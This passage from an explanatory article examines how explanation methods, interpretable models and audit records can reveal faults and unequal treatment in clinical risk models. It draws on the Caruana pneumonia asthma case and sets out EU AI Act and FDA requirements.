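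Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who trained the neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually admitted these patients at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Fast, intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

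Suppose, for illustration, that patients with asthma have a 20% risk of dying in ordinary care and a 5% risk in intensive care, and that all of them go to intensive care. If other patients have an 11% risk, an accurate model trained on the hospital's records would predict 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for everyone else. A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% would then send home every patient with asthma, although their risk without intensive care is at least 20%.

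The researchers knew ways to repair the neural network's asthma problem, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, because they could correct that pattern by setting one weight to zero or a positive number.

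Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They trained an additive model of the same type as the explainable boosting machine, with one term for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. This fits Rudin's argument that readable models need not be less accurate.

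The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its asthma graph showed this. Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not push the predictions up or down overall.

Caruana warns that leaving asthma out of the data does not solve the problem. A likely reason is that related inputs, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, would absorb part of the asthma effect, and nobody would know where to look for it. If asthma stays in the data, its own term captures most of the effect, and an expert can delete that term after training.

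Redrawing the term requires knowledge that the records may not contain. In the invented example, no patient with asthma received ordinary care, so the data do not show the 20% risk. A repaired model that predicted 20% would also look badly calibrated on past patients, because only 5% of those with asthma died.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the lower figure, because it correctly predicts who will survive under current treatment. An auditor therefore has to know which decision the model will inform before judging what it has learned.

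### What other explanations would have shown

Suppose an auditor had only the neural network and it had learned the invented figures, with asthma as its only input. If 10% of patients have asthma, the average predicted risk is 10.4%.

| Explanation | What it would show | How it could miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for a patient with asthma | Asthma: −5.4 percentage points | The auditor looks only at patients without asthma, for whom the value is +0.6 |
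| Global SHAP ranking by average size | Asthma: 1.1 points | The ranking leaves out the direction |
| Counterfactual for a patient with asthma | "Without asthma, the risk would be 11% and the hospital would admit the patient" | The software treats past diagnoses as fixed |
| Anchor for a patient with asthma | "IF the patient has asthma, THEN low risk" | In a larger model, other conditions may be enough for a low-risk result |

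Audits often start with global rankings, but many of these would hide this fault. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* summarises a logistic regression with odds ratios and uses mean decrease in Gini and permutation importance for its global explanations. An odds ratio below 1 would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. The other two measures give only the size of an input's influence, so asthma would look like an ordinary risk factor.

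Patients with low scores can also be in danger. If a hospital shows explanations only with alerts, nobody sees the explanation for a patient the model has wrongly rated as safe. An auditor has to request explanations for patients the model rates as low-risk, and let counterfactuals change diagnoses and ages, which a bedside tool would sensibly hold fixed.

A more direct check is to switch each yes-or-no input on and off and record how the prediction changes. The pneumonia data have 28 such inputs, so testing each one on all 14,199 patients takes about 400,000 model runs, which is manageable for a fast model. The results would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, without requiring anyone to interpret an attribution.

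None of these methods would show why asthma lowers the predicted risk. An attribution of −5.4 points could reflect better treatment, a coding error or a real protective effect. The researchers learned the likely reason by asking doctors who knew how hospitals treated these patients.

### Tests with planted and unknown faults

Researchers can measure how often explanations reveal a fault by planting one in a model and seeing whether people find it. The experiment on acute respiratory failure did this, and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. However, those clinicians were diagnosing patients, and an auditor comparing several hundred cases might notice a pattern that is invisible in a single case.

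Checking more cases will not help if the explanation method cannot detect the fault. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at detecting whether a neural network was sensitive to an input. An attribution near zero therefore does not prove that a network ignores a patient's insurance status. To check, an auditor should change that input and rerun the model. Random sampling can also hide a real change, as it did for LIME in most versions of Patel's age-band experiment.

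Unknown faults are harder to study because nobody has a complete list of them. The 1990s rule learner found the asthma pattern but missed several similar ones. The 2015 model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later reported the same pattern for heart disease. These patients may also have received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana suspects that the original neural network had learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns too. Finding and fixing one fault is therefore poor evidence that a model has no others.

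The graphs also revealed a problem with how heart rate was recorded. It was entered as 0 for 91% of patients, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered real readings, most would fall in a range for which the model had no training data. Test accuracy would not reveal this, because the test patients' records coded heart rate the same way.

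Many of the patterns that a readable model reveals still need to be checked. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86 and appears to fall after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, and that the jump at 86 might reflect different treatment of the very old or be an artefact. They think the fall after 100 is probably mild overfitting, because the data include few people of that age. They propose retraining the model on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. The same check would help with any suspicious pattern.

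Reading every term becomes impractical for a large model. Caruana and colleagues' second example, which predicts return to hospital within 30 days, has 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. They suggest sorting terms by importance, and one of their suggested measures is the largest contribution a term can make for any patient. This measure is better for finding a term that wrongly lowers the predicted risk of one patient in a thousand. Such a term would be near the bottom of most rankings because it hardly affects average accuracy.

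Developers can also make post hoc explanations hide what a model relies on, so an outside auditor needs access to the model itself.

### Reviewing one disputed case

One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%. The four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past 12 months, 10 in the past 6 months and 4 in the past 3. The next two came from large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. A reviewer could check each figure against the patient's record.

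These six terms together add 1.49 to the log-odds. The gap between this patient's log-odds and those for the average readmission rate of 8.9% is about 4.95, so the six terms account for only 30% of it. Many smaller terms make up the rest. A short list may be enough for a busy clinician, but a reviewer deciding whether the score was justified needs all of the terms, or at least their total.

Many disputes will probably be about a specific fact. Suppose 15 of the 19 recent stays belonged to another patient with the same name. The reviewer can correct the record, run the model again and see whether the result changes. As with a mistyped lactate value, this counterfactual needs no causal model. But the reviewer also has to correct any counts that depend on the wrong one, including the total of 40.

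LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same prediction, so a hospital should choose its method and settings before any dispute arises. Otherwise, each side could pick the explanation that suits it. Even an exact explanation explains only the score. Whether the doctor was right to follow the score also depends on what the doctor could see and knew at the time.

### Detecting unequal treatment

Fairness monitoring usually compares results between groups, such as the share of men and women who get an alert. Ferrara's 2026 thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal results can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a readmission model gives men and women the same average risk. Previous admissions add 4 percentage points to the predicted risk for men and subtract 4 for women, while living alone does the reverse. The effects cancel out, so comparing average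 predictions doesn't reveal the unequal treatment.

The thesis describes a test called the Equal Treatment Inspector, which works as follows:

1. Calculate Shapley values for each patient's prediction.
2. Train a second model to guess the patient's group from those values alone.
3. Check its guesses on other patients. If they are better than chance, the first model's reasoning differs between the groups.

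In the example, the second model would predict the patient's sex correctly every time. It uses attributions instead of the original inputs because the inputs can reveal sex even if the risk model doesn't use them. The advantage of using attributions depends on the version of SHAP, since conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero attribution to an input that the risk model doesn't use.

A positive result does not prove that a clinical model is unfair. Men normally have more haemoglobin than women, so attributions to haemoglobin could reveal a patient's sex even in a sensible model. The thesis addresses this difficulty separately with CONDOR, a method for auditing rankings. It removes the parts of the ranking and of group membership that the observed inputs can explain, then measures whether the remainders are related. An auditor still has to decide which inputs are legitimate grounds for a difference.

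Detection rates are also hard to estimate in small groups. If a model detects sepsis in 14 of 20 patients from a minority group, its detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. An auditor who compared the 70% with a fixed target of 80% might report a fault that does not exist. The thesis proposes adapting statistical tests to the size of the group and reporting the smallest difference they could detect.

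Monitoring over time also requires a fixed baseline. Suppose raised lactate adds 20 points to a model's risk estimates, and the share of patients with raised lactate grows from 50% in January to 60% in June. With January's average as the baseline, the mean attribution to lactate rises from 0 to 2 points. If the software recalculates the baseline every month, the mean is zero in both months and doesn't show the increase.

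### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build well-founded trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. A clinician who sees one patient's explanation often can't tell whether it is sensible, and has to rely on intuition. They instead recommend thorough validation on patients from the developer's own hospitals and from elsewhere, and they warn against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

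Their objection does not extend to audits. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations should be used to monitor systems and catch their flaws and biases.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection to case-level explanations applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the viewer can't know whether the model has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But inputs in a patient's record, such as glucose or body mass index, have a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether they are sensible reasons for a prediction. A clinician who notices an odd reason can report it, which may uncover a fault that affects many patients.

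In a related argument, McCoy and colleagues point out that doctors use some drugs without knowing how they work, provided that trials show a benefit. Cinà and colleagues reply that developers don't have to choose between validation and explanation, because they should validate every model anyway. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can show that a model is clinically implausible before a trial begins. They add that a better comparison than drugs is complex equipment such as an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate, partly because they need to understand how it can fail.

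The pneumonia case supports Cinà and colleagues on this last use of explanations. The neural network would have passed validation on past patients, while a model with a corrected asthma term might have failed. Testing at another hospital would not have revealed the fault if that hospital also sent patients with asthma to intensive care. A trial could have revealed it, but only by putting patients at risk.

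The asthma case is weaker evidence for explaining individual predictions to clinicians, the practice Ghassemi and colleagues mainly object to, because the researchers found the pattern in a rule that covered all patients and had time to discuss it. A clear input name also does not show how the model uses that input. The reasons given for a wrong prediction can look sensible, as they did in LIME's explanation of the heart-attack model's false alarm.

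Many researchers do not thoroughly explain or validate their models. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Only 16 (9%) reported an explicit explanation method, so at most 16 could have tested whether their explanations were accurate or useful. Twelve studies assessed calibration, and four tested a model on an independent external cohort or dataset. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high in 164 of the 169 evaluations. They searched only one database, so these shares could differ in a wider sample, and kidney disease may not be typical of other fields.

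### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act is law, but its main duties for clinical risk models do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, and the new dates depend on how the Act classifies a system. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and covers AI products that need an outside safety assessment under those laws.

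| Article | What it asks for | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it | Same as Article 13 |
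| 86 | Organisations using Annex III systems must, on request, explain the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect a person | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, because the July regulation did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful that a patient could rely on the article before then.

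The Act does not require an explanation method such as SHAP, though people often say it does. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what an overseer might use. A developer could choose a transparent model, a post hoc method or clear guidance on what each score means, provided that users can interpret the output. Neither article requires a justification for each automated clinical decision, although *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* claims that regulations legally require one.

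Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a patient ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough, because it does not show what the nurse or doctor did with the score. A hospital might instead say that the software recommended level 3, that breathing rate was the main reason, and that a nurse examined the patient and agreed. The right does not cover a ward-deterioration model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, though other laws may give patients similar rights.

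A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The July regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also creates a power to limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14 for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The European Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027, so developers of medical devices do not yet know exactly what they will have to do.

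The July regulation also adds Article 4a, which lets developers and hospitals use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they meet strict safeguards. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support addresses the narrower question of which software is not regulated as a medical device. The current version replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The legal condition about independent review, described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is meant to keep health professionals from relying primarily on the software.

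According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet this condition, the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Much of this list is evidence of validation, and none of it is an attribution or a counterfactual. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, so it sets no separate explanation standard for black boxes.

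The National Law Review reports that the 2026 version also removed most of the wording that automatically disqualified software for time-critical decisions under a separate condition. The FDA now considers urgency, together with the software's level of automation, when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis for a recommendation. Triage software may often still be disqualified, since the FDA doubts that clinicians have time for such a review.

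### What an audit record should store

*Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific model version. Reproducing an explanation takes more than that, because the same model and patient can produce different attributions with a different baseline, sample or method. An adequate record would contain the following:

| Item to store | Why a reviewer needs it |
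|---|---|
| Model version, alert threshold and any manual corrections | To rerun the prediction, including edits such as a redrawn asthma term |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them, with times | To reproduce the effects of rounding, or of recording a normal heart rate as 0 |
| Original readings, and which values were missing | To find typing errors and values that the software filled in |
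| Predicted risk and its scale | To avoid confusing log-odds with percentage points |
| Explanation method, variant and software version | To distinguish, for example, interventional from path-dependent TreeSHAP |
| Baseline patient or background group | To reproduce SHAP values or Integrated Gradients |
| Number of samples or steps, distance settings and random seed | To repeat methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP |
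| Inputs that a counterfactual could change, permitted ranges and donor patients | To repeat the search under the same limits |
| The explanation as displayed, with the time and the user | To establish what the clinician saw |
| The clinician's decision and the patient's outcome | To check whether the prediction was right and whether it affected care |

Published studies give some of these settings, such as the number of samples for LIME. A hospital needs the same details for its own software, and may have to ask the supplier for them. Article 13 of the AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret its logs.

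A hospital could keep the inputs for every score and calculate most explanations only when an auditor asks for them, because the inputs take up little space. The retrospective test of eCARTv5 produced 132.9 million scores with 97 inputs each, which makes about 12.9 billion input values. At four bytes per value, they take up 52 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The hospital should save the explanations that clinicians saw, exactly as displayed, because rerunning a method such as DiCE may not reproduce them. The background group used to compute attributions may consist of real patients' records, so it also needs careful handling. Using a fixed reference patient instead avoids keeping an extra copy of those records, but it changes what the attributions mean.

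A hospital can test its records by picking a few old alerts each year and asking someone who did not build the system to reproduce their scores and explanations. This gives the hospital a chance to find mismatches before the records are needed in a dispute about a patient's death.
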